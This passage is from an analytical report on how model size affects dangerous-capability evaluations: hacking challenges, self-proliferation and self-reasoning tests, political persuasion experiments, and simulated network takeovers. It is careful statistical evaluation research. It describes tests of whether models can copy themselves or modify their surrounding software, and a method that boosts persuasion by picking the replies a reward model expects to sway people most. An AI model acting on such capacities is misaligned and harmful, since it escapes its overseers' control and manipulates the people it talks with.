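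The table omits Gemini 1.0 Pro, so it doesn't compare models of different sizes from the same generation. Google did test Pro on capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line, but gave no score for it. Google reported that Ultra could solve various entry-level challenges and that all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning.

The gap between Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on InterCode is a good example of how little a difference of this size can establish. Gemma solved 34 of 76 challenges, a proportion of 0.447, and Ultra solved 28, a proportion of 0.368. The difference is 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n attempts, the standard error of the difference is

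√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With these numbers, it is

√[(0.447 × 0.553 + 0.368 × 0.632)/76] ≈ 0.079.

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.079 ± 1.96 × 0.079 ≈ −0.08 to +0.23.

Gemma could be anywhere from 8 points worse than Ultra to 23 points better on challenges of this kind. By the same calculation, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Gemma by 37 points, with an interval from 23 to 51, so that difference is clearly real.

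The formula treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated, although both models faced the same 76 challenges. Results for each challenge would allow a sharper comparison, because the published totals show only that Gemma solved six more than Ultra. If Gemma solved everything that Ultra solved and six more, their results would differ on six challenges, all in Gemma's favour. That would happen only about 1.6% of the time if each difference were equally likely to favour either model. If Gemma instead solved 18 that Ultra missed, and Ultra solved 12 that Gemma missed, the lead would still be six, but it would be unremarkable.

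The order also depends on the test. Ultra solved three of the 13 internal challenges and Gemma solved one, but with so few challenges this means very little. Google DeepMind also gave the models multiple-choice questions about whether code had security flaws. Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved more than twice as many InterCode challenges as Ultra, but it scored lower on two of the three question sets that both took, SPI (56% against 59%) and SecretPatch (67% against 74%), and slightly higher on the third, DiverseVul (58% against 54%). Most of these scores are close to chance, so they can't show much difference between models. SecretPatch is the exception, and Ultra, the older model, did best on it. Skill at spotting flaws in code apparently didn't improve along with skill at breaking into servers.

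### Self-proliferation

The self-proliferation tests consisted of ten tasks, divided into 45 milestones. No model completed any of the ten unaided. Gemma 2 27B failed even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

| Result | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed end to end | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tasks with every milestone passed | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
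| Milestones passed | 16 of 45 (36%) | 22 of 45 (49%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| Expert bits for all ten tasks | 13,026 | 12,462 | 11,046 |

A model can pass every milestone of a task and still fail the task because Google DeepMind also tested the milestones individually.

The milestone scores also suggest that ten tasks were too few to separate these models by complete successes. A task had 4.5 milestones on average. If every milestone were equally hard and success on each were independent, Gemini 1.5 Pro would complete about 7% of tasks (0.556^4.5), Gemma about 4% and Ultra about 1%. At those rates, Gemma and Ultra would each probably fail all ten tasks, and 1.5 Pro would have a 48% chance of doing so. These assumptions are crude, but the zeros in the first row are roughly what we would expect from the milestone scores, and they could hide a sevenfold difference in completion rate.

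The milestone counts also have wide margins of error. Gemma's 13-point lead over Ultra has a rough interval from −7 to +34, and the interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro's 20-point lead just reaches zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because milestones from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Expert bits measure how much help a model would need. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. To pick out the right option from n equally likely ones takes log₂ n bits, so an expert who points to the correct one of eight possible next steps provides 3 bits. More generally, a step that the model would take with probability p is worth

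−log₂ p bits.

Google DeepMind measured how many bits an expert would have to provide for the model to finish each task, and added them up. If the bits come from the model's own probabilities, a model that needs b bits would finish the task without help about once in 2^b attempts, or about once in 1,000 attempts for ten bits. The averages were 1,303 bits per task for Ultra, 1,246 for Gemma and 1,105 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the chance of finishing a typical task without help would be practically zero.

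This measure is useful because it can show progress even when every model scores zero, but it makes the progress look smaller than the milestones do. Gemma passed 38% more milestones than Ultra but needed only 4% fewer bits, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% more and needed 15% fewer. A few very demanding tasks may account for most of the total, with the newer models improving mainly on the easier steps. This is a guess, because the total doesn't show which tasks the bits came from. The total also has no margin of error and presumably depends on which solution the expert had in mind.

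The bits also don't fit well with the estimates of 1% to 7% above. Both calculations start from the same tasks, but the estimates treat every milestone as equally hard, while the bits count the full difficulty of the hardest steps. The bits are probably more accurate for the hard tasks, and the milestones are more informative about the easy ones.

Google had earlier tested agents built on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, and found that neither was close to succeeding on most self-proliferation tasks. It again published no figures for Pro, so readers cannot tell whether Ultra, the larger model, was any closer to self-proliferation.

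### Self-reasoning

Google reports its self-reasoning results only as a brief summary in words, which covers Pro and Ultra together. In the situational-awareness test, the two models were "generally incapable" of noticing, without hints, when they could usefully modify the software around them.

That result could mean that size made no difference, or that the test was too hard for a difference to appear. It also covers only performance without hints. A model that fails to notice an opportunity may still be able to use it once someone points it out, and models in the same family could differ in that ability even if they are equally bad at noticing. Separate scores with and without hints would have distinguished the two abilities. Google DeepMind left self-reasoning out of the Gemma 2 tests.

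### A newer small model against an older large one

Gemma 2 27B did about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra or better on most of these tests. It is almost certainly much smaller than Ultra, which Google trained on chips spread over several data centres. Google emphasised in its launch announcement, *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*, that the 27B model runs on a single high-end GPU, competes with models more than twice its size, and performs at a level that only proprietary models had reached the previous December.

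It would be easy to conclude that size hardly matters for hacking, but the comparison can't support that. Two things changed between the models. Gemma is newer, which should raise its score by some amount G, and it is smaller, which should lower its score by some amount S. The InterCode result gives only the difference:

G − S = 8 points.

If size has no effect, S is 0 and newer methods raised Gemma's score by 8 points. If Gemma's smaller size lowered its score by 20 points, newer methods raised it by 28, and if the smaller size lowered it by 40, newer methods raised it by 48. All three cases fit the data equally well, and the 8-point difference could itself be anything from −8 to 23.

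The comparison with CodeGemma has the opposite problem. Gemma 2 27B is both newer and larger than CodeGemma 7B, so the two effects add up to 29 points (G + S = 29). G also includes any effect of CodeGemma's extra training on code. Google DeepMind correctly reported a significant increase in capabilities, but the increase could come from either G or S.

With siblings, the two effects can be separated, and the Gemma team had the data to do it for ordinary conversation. Human raters held conversations with several models in 500 scenarios, such as brainstorming or making a plan, and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

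| Model | Generation | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | first | 3.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | second | 3.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | second | 4.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B | second | 4.20 |

Satisfaction rises with size within the second generation, so the smaller model's higher score in the first two rows does not mean that smaller models make better conversation partners. If scores are interpolated on a logarithmic scale of size, a second-generation model with 7 billion parameters would score about 3.96. The newer generation therefore raised satisfaction by about 0.64 points at a fixed size, and going from 7B down to 2B lowered it by about 0.32, which leaves the observed gain of 0.32. The estimate relies on interpolation between two models, and satisfaction with a chat is not a dangerous capability. Still, the change of generation had a larger effect than a roughly threefold difference in size,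 though size also had a clear effect.

The same calculation for hacking would have required InterCode scores for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. CodeGemma 7B could have served as an imperfect substitute for the older generation. The challenges were automated, and both smaller models were already available.

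## Randomised experiments on persuasion across model sizes

Google's persuasion tests of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra had too few volunteers to detect a moderate effect of model size. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several other institutions have run larger experiments on political opinions, with tens of thousands of participants and up to 24 models.

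In these experiments, chance decides who reads a model's message or talks with the model, and who joins a control group that gets no persuasion. Everyone rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is

effect = average agreement in the treatment group − average agreement in the control group,

in percentage points. If the control group averages 50 and the treatment group 56, the effect is 6 points. Everyone may have moved by 6 points, or a few people by much more. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the model.

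Researchers in these experiments randomly assign people to models, which gives good estimates of how persuasive each finished model is. They can't randomly assign the models' sizes, so the link between size and persuasiveness is still a correlation, which other differences between the models could distort.

People disagree widely about politics, so small effects are hard to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

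n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

people per model, where SD is the standard deviation of their answers. If the SD is 30 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,600 people per model. Asking for opinions before as well as after the treatment can reduce that number considerably.

### Single messages from 24 models

The first of the large experiments used written messages. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models each write three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults took part. About three quarters read one message from a model, 5% read one by a human author, and the rest, the control group, read nothing.

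Twenty-two of the models were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers started with the pretrained versions and post-trained each on the same 10,000 instruction-following examples. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had already been post-trained by their developers, and their sizes are not public.

A model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters should differ by

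1.26 × ln(N₂/N₁) points.

The estimated slope is 1.26 points per unit of the natural log of model size, so doubling the size adds about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.693) and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 (1.26 × 2.303, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.3). The size effect remained when the researchers allowed each model family its own baseline, which comes close to comparing models within the same family. The effect also varied by issue. If the slopes for different issues are normally distributed, the published spread would put most of them between about −0.4 and 3.0, so size may not matter at all on some issues.

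Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as "sharply diminishing returns", which is true per parameter. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters gains 2.9 points, and going from 70 to 700 billion adds ten times as many parameters for the same gain. But developers tend to multiply the size of their models rather than add a fixed amount. If they increased it tenfold every few years, a logarithmic curve would mean a steady rise in persuasiveness.

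The researchers also stress that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because Qwen1.5-7B was one of 14 models in the smallest size group. The assignment probabilities imply that each of those models had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for each commercial model. With so few readers per model, the best result among the 14 is likely to be partly luck.

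### Coherence as an explanation

Larger models might be more persuasive because they argue better, or because they more reliably produce a usable argument. To find out which, the researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 97% of the judgements. GPT-4 matched their scores 96% of the time, so they used it to score the rest.

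This "task completion" score was the only tested feature that significantly predicted a model's persuasiveness; message length, readability, and moral and emotional language did not. Models that averaged 2 points or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect. Once the analysis controlled for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

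A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose every usable message moves readers by E points, whichever model wrote it, and an unusable one moves nobody. If a share q of a model's messages is usable, its average effect is

q × E.

Suppose a usable message has a persuasive effect of 9 points and an unusable one has none. A small model with half its messages usable then has an average effect of 4.5 points, a larger model with 90% usable has 8.1, and a model that never fails has 9. The larger model's average is higher only because more of its messages are usable. Two models with the same share of usable messages have the same average effect whatever their sizes, so the size effect disappears when the analysis holds that share constant.

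In the real data, size and task completion rise together, so there are few large incoherent models or tiny coherent ones with which to separate their effects. The effect of size is also not necessarily zero just because it is no longer statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory, and task completion could be a proxy for something unmeasured, such as the quality of the argument. Both commercial models received the maximum task completion score, so the score could not distinguish better arguments above that level.

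The 2024 preprint stated that size seemed to help "only to the extent" that it improved task completion. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that coherence may account for the advantage. If it does, a model needs to be large enough to write a competent 200-word argument, and extra size adds little after that. This would weaken the case for testing only the largest model in a family, because some smaller models in the family would be about as persuasive.

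### The shape of the curve and the assumed sizes

The journal version also dropped "log scaling law" from the title and compared five kinds of curve. A log-logistic curve fitted best. It is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of size, so it levels off. It scored about 9 points better than the logarithmic curve on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra constants. On BIC, which penalises them more heavily, the gap was only 1.5 points. The average error in predicting a model left out of the fit was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one.

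These small differences in fit lead to quite different forecasts. The log-logistic curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while a power law predicts a difference of perhaps as much as 5 points. Extending the slope of 1.26 gives 5.8 points, although that slope comes from a different statistical model and is only roughly comparable.

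Only four of the 24 models had more than 40 billion parameters, so the evidence for levelling off depends largely on them. Two of these were the commercial models. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, as a cautious lower bound. Unconfirmed reports suggest about 1.7 trillion.

The size assumed for the commercial models changes the slope at the top of the curve. Suppose a commercial model is 2 points more persuasive than an open model with 72 billion parameters. If the commercial model has 300 billion, it is 4.2 times as large, and the gain is 3.2 points per tenfold increase in size. If it has 1.7 trillion, it is 24 times as large, and the gain is 1.5 points per tenfold increase. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar overall results under either assumption, though support for curves that level off was stronger when they assumed the models were very large. But nobody can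 check which size is right, and the commercial models also had much more elaborate post-training than the others.

### Conversations

People mostly use chatbots through conversation, so tests of single messages may understate how persuasive the models can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with the larger GPT-4.5.

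The study measures model size by "effective compute", which here means plain training compute. For example, the figure for Qwen1.5-7B is exactly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The researchers tuned some open models themselves, all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other models came with their developers' post-training.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
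|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Uniform post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The study in the middle row provides the best evidence so far that scale itself makes models more persuasive. Post-training was the same for every model, the sizes are public, and training compute varied by a factor of about 5,000. A flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so the effect of scale showed no clear sign of levelling off within that range. However, most of the models came from two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, whose training data differed.

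The interval in the last row includes zero, but it also includes 1.59 and 1.83, so it doesn't show that size stops mattering once developers have tuned their models. In a direct comparison, the slope for developer-tuned models was 1.41 points lower, with an interval from 0.13 to 2.76. That is some evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't say why the slope is lower. The four most recent models show how irregular the pattern is:

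| Model | Presumed training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 points |

Grok-3 used the most compute but was less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, which used perhaps a twelfth as much. Differences in post-training probably explain much of this. But the compute figures are outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, and the one for GPT-4.5 is based on industry insiders' remarks that it used about ten times the compute of GPT-4.

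Random errors in such estimates flatten the slope. If V is the true variance of log compute among the models and U the variance of the errors, the fitted slope is roughly

true slope × V / (V + U).

Errors with a quarter of the variance of the true values would shrink the slope by 20%. The slope for the developer-tuned models is especially vulnerable to this because their presumed compute varies by a factor of only about 360, so the true values have a small variance. The overall figure of 1.59 relies partly on the same compute estimates, so the 1.83 from the uniformly tuned models is safer to use.

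### Why the two slopes are hard to compare

The figure of 1.26 for messages is per unit of natural logarithm, while the figure of 1.59 for conversations is per tenfold increase. Expressed per tenfold increase, the figures are 2.9 for messages and 1.6 for conversations. This difference does not necessarily mean that size matters more for messages than for conversations.

The slopes from the two studies can't be compared directly, because the message study counts parameters and the conversation study counts compute. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same amount of text, compute also rises tenfold, and the conversation slope predicts a gain of 1.6 points. If the amount of text rises tenfold too, compute rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain is 3.2 points. The message study's 2.9 points fall between these values.

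The message study also included much smaller models, some of which could barely write on topic. Any improvement from incoherent to coherent text makes its slope steeper. The two studies took place in different countries and covered different issues, and the second used newer models.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages. Testing this would require the same models at many sizes in both formats, and only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were tested in both. The percentages above imply that single messages from each model moved readers by about 7 points, although GPT-4.5 presumably had over five times the compute. This fits the suggestion, but two models tested on different sets of issues are very weak evidence.

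### Post-training and prompts at a fixed size

The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points when compared directly in one experiment. The fitted slopes imply that a developer would need roughly 80 to 160 times as much training compute to get the same gain from scale. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training, which is plausible, though OpenAI has not published the size of either.

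This comparison slightly overstates the effect of post-training relative to size, because it compares one of the largest gaps in the study with an average effect of size. It is also hard to reconcile with a pilot for the message study, in which four versions of Llama-2-7B with different post-training did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. However, the pilot had only 2,325 participants, fewer than 600 per version, so it could easily have missed a gap of 3 points.

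The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, they trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This made two open Llama 3.1 models more persuasive by 2.32 points on average. The one with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For comparison, based on the slope of 1.83, replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with the 405-billion-parameter one would add 3.1 points.

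The 8-billion-parameter model became that persuasive with help from a much larger model, because the reward model that selected each of its replies was a version of GPT-4o. When the reward model was used without fine-tuning, the small model's parameters did not change, so the method is closer to elicitation than to post-training, although the study classes it as post-training. Someone with only a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might select replies less well.

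Among models that developers had already tuned, the reward model added 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' replies vary less, so picking the best one gains less. If so, selecting replies this way would narrow the gap between lightly tuned small models and commercial ones.

Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt. It averaged 10.60 points when the model was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, and 8.34 points when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points.

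However, the same prompt doesn't help every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information prompt in an experiment with 12,988 people and four commercial models. They measured the share of people who took the model's side, so their results in points are not comparable with those above.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
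|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |

GPT-4.1 came second with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. Its drop of 4.4 points has a margin of error of about 3.2. A study of sibling models could have the same problem, because even if every size gets the same prompt, that prompt may suit one size better than another. Using several prompts, as the conversation experiments did, reduces that risk.

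The ranking also doesn't support the idea that larger models persuade more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from one of Google's cheaper tiers, was about as persuasive as GPT-4.1 or more so on both issues in the experiment. But all four models' sizes are undisclosed and the models come from different developers, so the ranking isn't evidence against an effect of size either.

### Opinions, donations and votes

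All the slopes above are based on opinions that people stated right after reading a message or finishing a conversation. In the conversation study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The study has no estimate of how the remaining effect varies with model size, so it is unclear whether larger models also produce more durable changes.

Neither size study measured what people did. The Oxford group later did so in a comparison of AI with human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants received £1 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

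The 2026 study also cites earlier evidence that a model's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at prompting political action. How a model's effect on opinions changes with size may therefore be a poor guide to how its effect on donations changes. None of these experiments measured votes.

### AI against expert persuaders

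Most of the 2026 study concerned opinions on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who helped to choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI models were nevertheless more persuasive than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
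| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger in that round.

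These results provide a lot of evidence about how AI compares with people, but almost no direct evidence about the effect of model size. The six models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their sizes are undisclosed, and the main comparisons pool them. The experiments included no smaller models from the same families, so it is unclear whether a small model would also have beaten the debaters or lost badly.

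One part of the study bears on size indirectly. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. With the models otherwise the same, these limits had a larger effect than the earlier slopes predict for a hundredfold change in training compute.

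The likely reason is that the number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate. In the 2025 conversation experiments, each additional claim was also associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Small models can also write long replies quickly, so they might keep much of the advantage over people if they can produce relevant claims as readily as large models. The 2026 study didn't test whether they can. Small models' claims would probably be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy rose with size among the uniformly tuned models, although developers' post-training could undo this benefit. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter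 Llama. But lower accuracy might not make a small model much less persuasive, since participants in the 2026 study largely couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

### Models as listeners

An experiment with many sizes of a current model family would answer the question more directly, but it would need well over a thousand people per model. Artificial tests are much cheaper, but their results on size are inconsistent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that persuasiveness rises with model size in purpose-built tasks. Its leading models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, come from three developers, so the effects of size again can't be separated from those of post-training.

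*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compares how well larger and smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families persuade other models. The larger models were more persuasive overall, but mostly in groups where all the models were the same. They had no consistent advantage in mixed groups, where the smaller Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the larger ones. Small Qwen models, however, had little success persuading large Qwen models. Because the measured effect of size depends on which model is being persuaded, it is risky to assume that humans would respond in the same way.

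## Hacking tasks across model sizes

Computers can score most hacking tests, so comparing model sizes doesn't require the thousands of volunteers that persuasion research does. There are three main kinds of hacking test, and size may matter differently in each. Knowledge questions depend heavily on stored facts, and Li's work on obscure facts suggests that models with more total parameters store more of them. A single CTF challenge also requires reasoning and the use of software tools. An attack on a simulated network requires dozens of steps in sequence, so a small difference in reliability per step can decide whether the model finishes.

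### Knowledge questions

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collects 437 multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams. The questions cover Cisco networking, Fortinet's security products, general principles for protecting industrial control systems, and IEC 62443, a formal standard for such systems. A model got a point only if it picked every correct option and no wrong one.

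Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Keppler and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between size and average accuracy, though they give no coefficient. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 with 1 trillion parameters, were among the best. But Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B came close to Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 and 17 times their respective sizes. Llama 2 70B scored far below newer models of its size. Keppler and colleagues credit better training methods and data for the newer models' higher scores, although Gemma 3 scored lower on average than Gemma 2. Since Kimi K2 is also one of the newer models, part of the correlation may reflect release date.

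Comparing models within one generation gives clearer evidence. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026) lists scores on 1,000 questions in which a model reads the description of a software flaw and names its standard category. Llama 3 8B got 44.7% right and Llama 3 70B got 65.9%, a gap of 21 points, with a margin of error of about 4. However, a security model from Cisco with 8 billion parameters scored 72.0%, and a model with 125 million parameters, trained for this one task, scored 75.6%. On a narrow task like this, specialised training can more than make up for a 560-fold difference in size.

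Size can still matter after specialised training. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes security-tuned models with 4, 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better on a multiple-choice test about cyber threats. The 20B model was also best at classifying flaws, while the other three tied for second.

Keppler and colleagues also split each exam into thirds by difficulty. On the hardest third of the IEC 62443 questions, accuracy hardly rose with size and stayed below 40% even for the largest models. They conclude that increasing a model's size is not enough to give it this kind of specialised knowledge. That may be right, but the hardest third has only about 18 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 30% could easily score anywhere from 10% to 50%.

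The way the questions were sorted also tends to flatten the curve. Keppler and colleagues ranked questions by average accuracy across all models. A question that large models answer and small ones fail has a middling average, so it tends to land in the middle third, while questions that every model fails land in the hardest third. Sorting can't fully explain the flattening, because accuracy on the Cisco questions rose with size in all three thirds. Two older tests of general computer security showed a ceiling effect, with even smaller models scoring close to 100% on most questions.

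To distinguish between the best models, Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of the exams by removing every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. Ministral 3B's score fell from 62% to 18%, while the top models lost little. But Ministral 3B was one of those three small models, which made much of its fall inevitable. The harder version exaggerates the gap between it and the large models.

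*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) makes the unusual claim that security scores rise with model size, peak at an intermediate size and then fall. The evidence is a plot of twelve models that differ in much more than size, so a few large models with weaker security training could produce the same pattern.

### Single challenges

The most useful comparison of siblings on CTF challenges comes from Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and three of the older Qwen2.5 on 323 challenges. Each model had one attempt per challenge, with the same software for running commands and a limit of 40 turns. These are the challenges solved, converted from percentages:

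| Model | InterCode-CTF (high-school level) | NYU CTF Bench (university level) | Cybench (professional level) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38 of 91 | 3 of 192 | 2 of 40 | 43 (13%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 55 of 91 | 5 of 192 | 5 of 40 | 65 (20%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 60 of 91 | 9 of 192 | 2 of 40 | 71 (22%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 of 91 | 4 of 192 | 0 of 40 | 35 (11%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 of 91 | 6 of 192 | 2 of 40 | 48 (15%) |
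| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 91 | 9 of 192 | 4 of 40 | 75 (23%) |

(Google's InterCode scores for Gemini and Gemma are not comparable with these.)

In both families the largest model clearly beat the smallest, by 9 points for Qwen3 and 12 for Qwen2.5, each with a margin of error of about 6. The shape of the curve is much less certain, because the differences between neighbouring sizes also have margins of error of 5 to 6 points. Qwen3 made most of its gain between 8B and 14B, which looks like diminishing returns, and Qwen2.5 between 14B and 32B, which looks like acceleration, but both families could easily follow the same curve.

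Qwen3 32B solved 28 more challenges than Qwen3 8B, and InterCode, the easiest collection, accounts for 22 of them. All six models solved almost none of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Qwen3 8B and 32B each solved two challenges in Cybench, so an evaluator who used only that collection would have found no difference between them.

Zhuo and colleagues then trained the models on about 9,500 simulated hacking sessions. The Qwen3 totals rose to 75, 94 and 108. The larger models still solved more, but the trained 8B model solved slightly more than the untrained 32B. They gave the same training to a 7B model that another team had tuned for software engineering, and it went from solving none of the 91 InterCode challenges to solving 42. Its original zero was probably due more to its earlier training than to its size, since the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B had solved 31.

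Two models of the same size can also differ more than two models of different sizes from the same family. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that were post-trained differently from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The checkpoint solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench, while the two models solved 4.8% and 23.4%. The 19-point gap between them is about six times the gap between Qwen3 8B and 32B on the same benchmark, though the two studies used different set-ups.

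### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones.

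Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference in completed attacks could be due to chance. The step counts are better evidence of a real gap, but the only measure of spread AISI published was the range between the best and worst runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

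The formula for long tasks gives a rough estimate of the gap per step. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would correspond to a success rate of 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps to 97.6%. Opus 4.6 would then finish about 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview about 46%, so a difference of 2.3 percentage points per step would roughly double the number of completed attacks.

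Both models finished less often than this calculation predicts. With ten runs each, that could be chance, but some steps are probably much harder than others, so runs tend to stop at the same places. AISI saw a similar pattern in a later test, when the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

None of this shows how much size contributed, because Anthropic has not published the size of either model. A second result gives further reason not to assume that size made the difference. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six could be chance, but together with the Cooling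 Tower result it suggests that the model had improved. A later checkpoint of a model normally has the same number of parameters, so the improvement probably came from further training.

The token limit also affects the comparison. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a comparison at 10 million tokens would probably show a smaller gap. Two of the older models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million.

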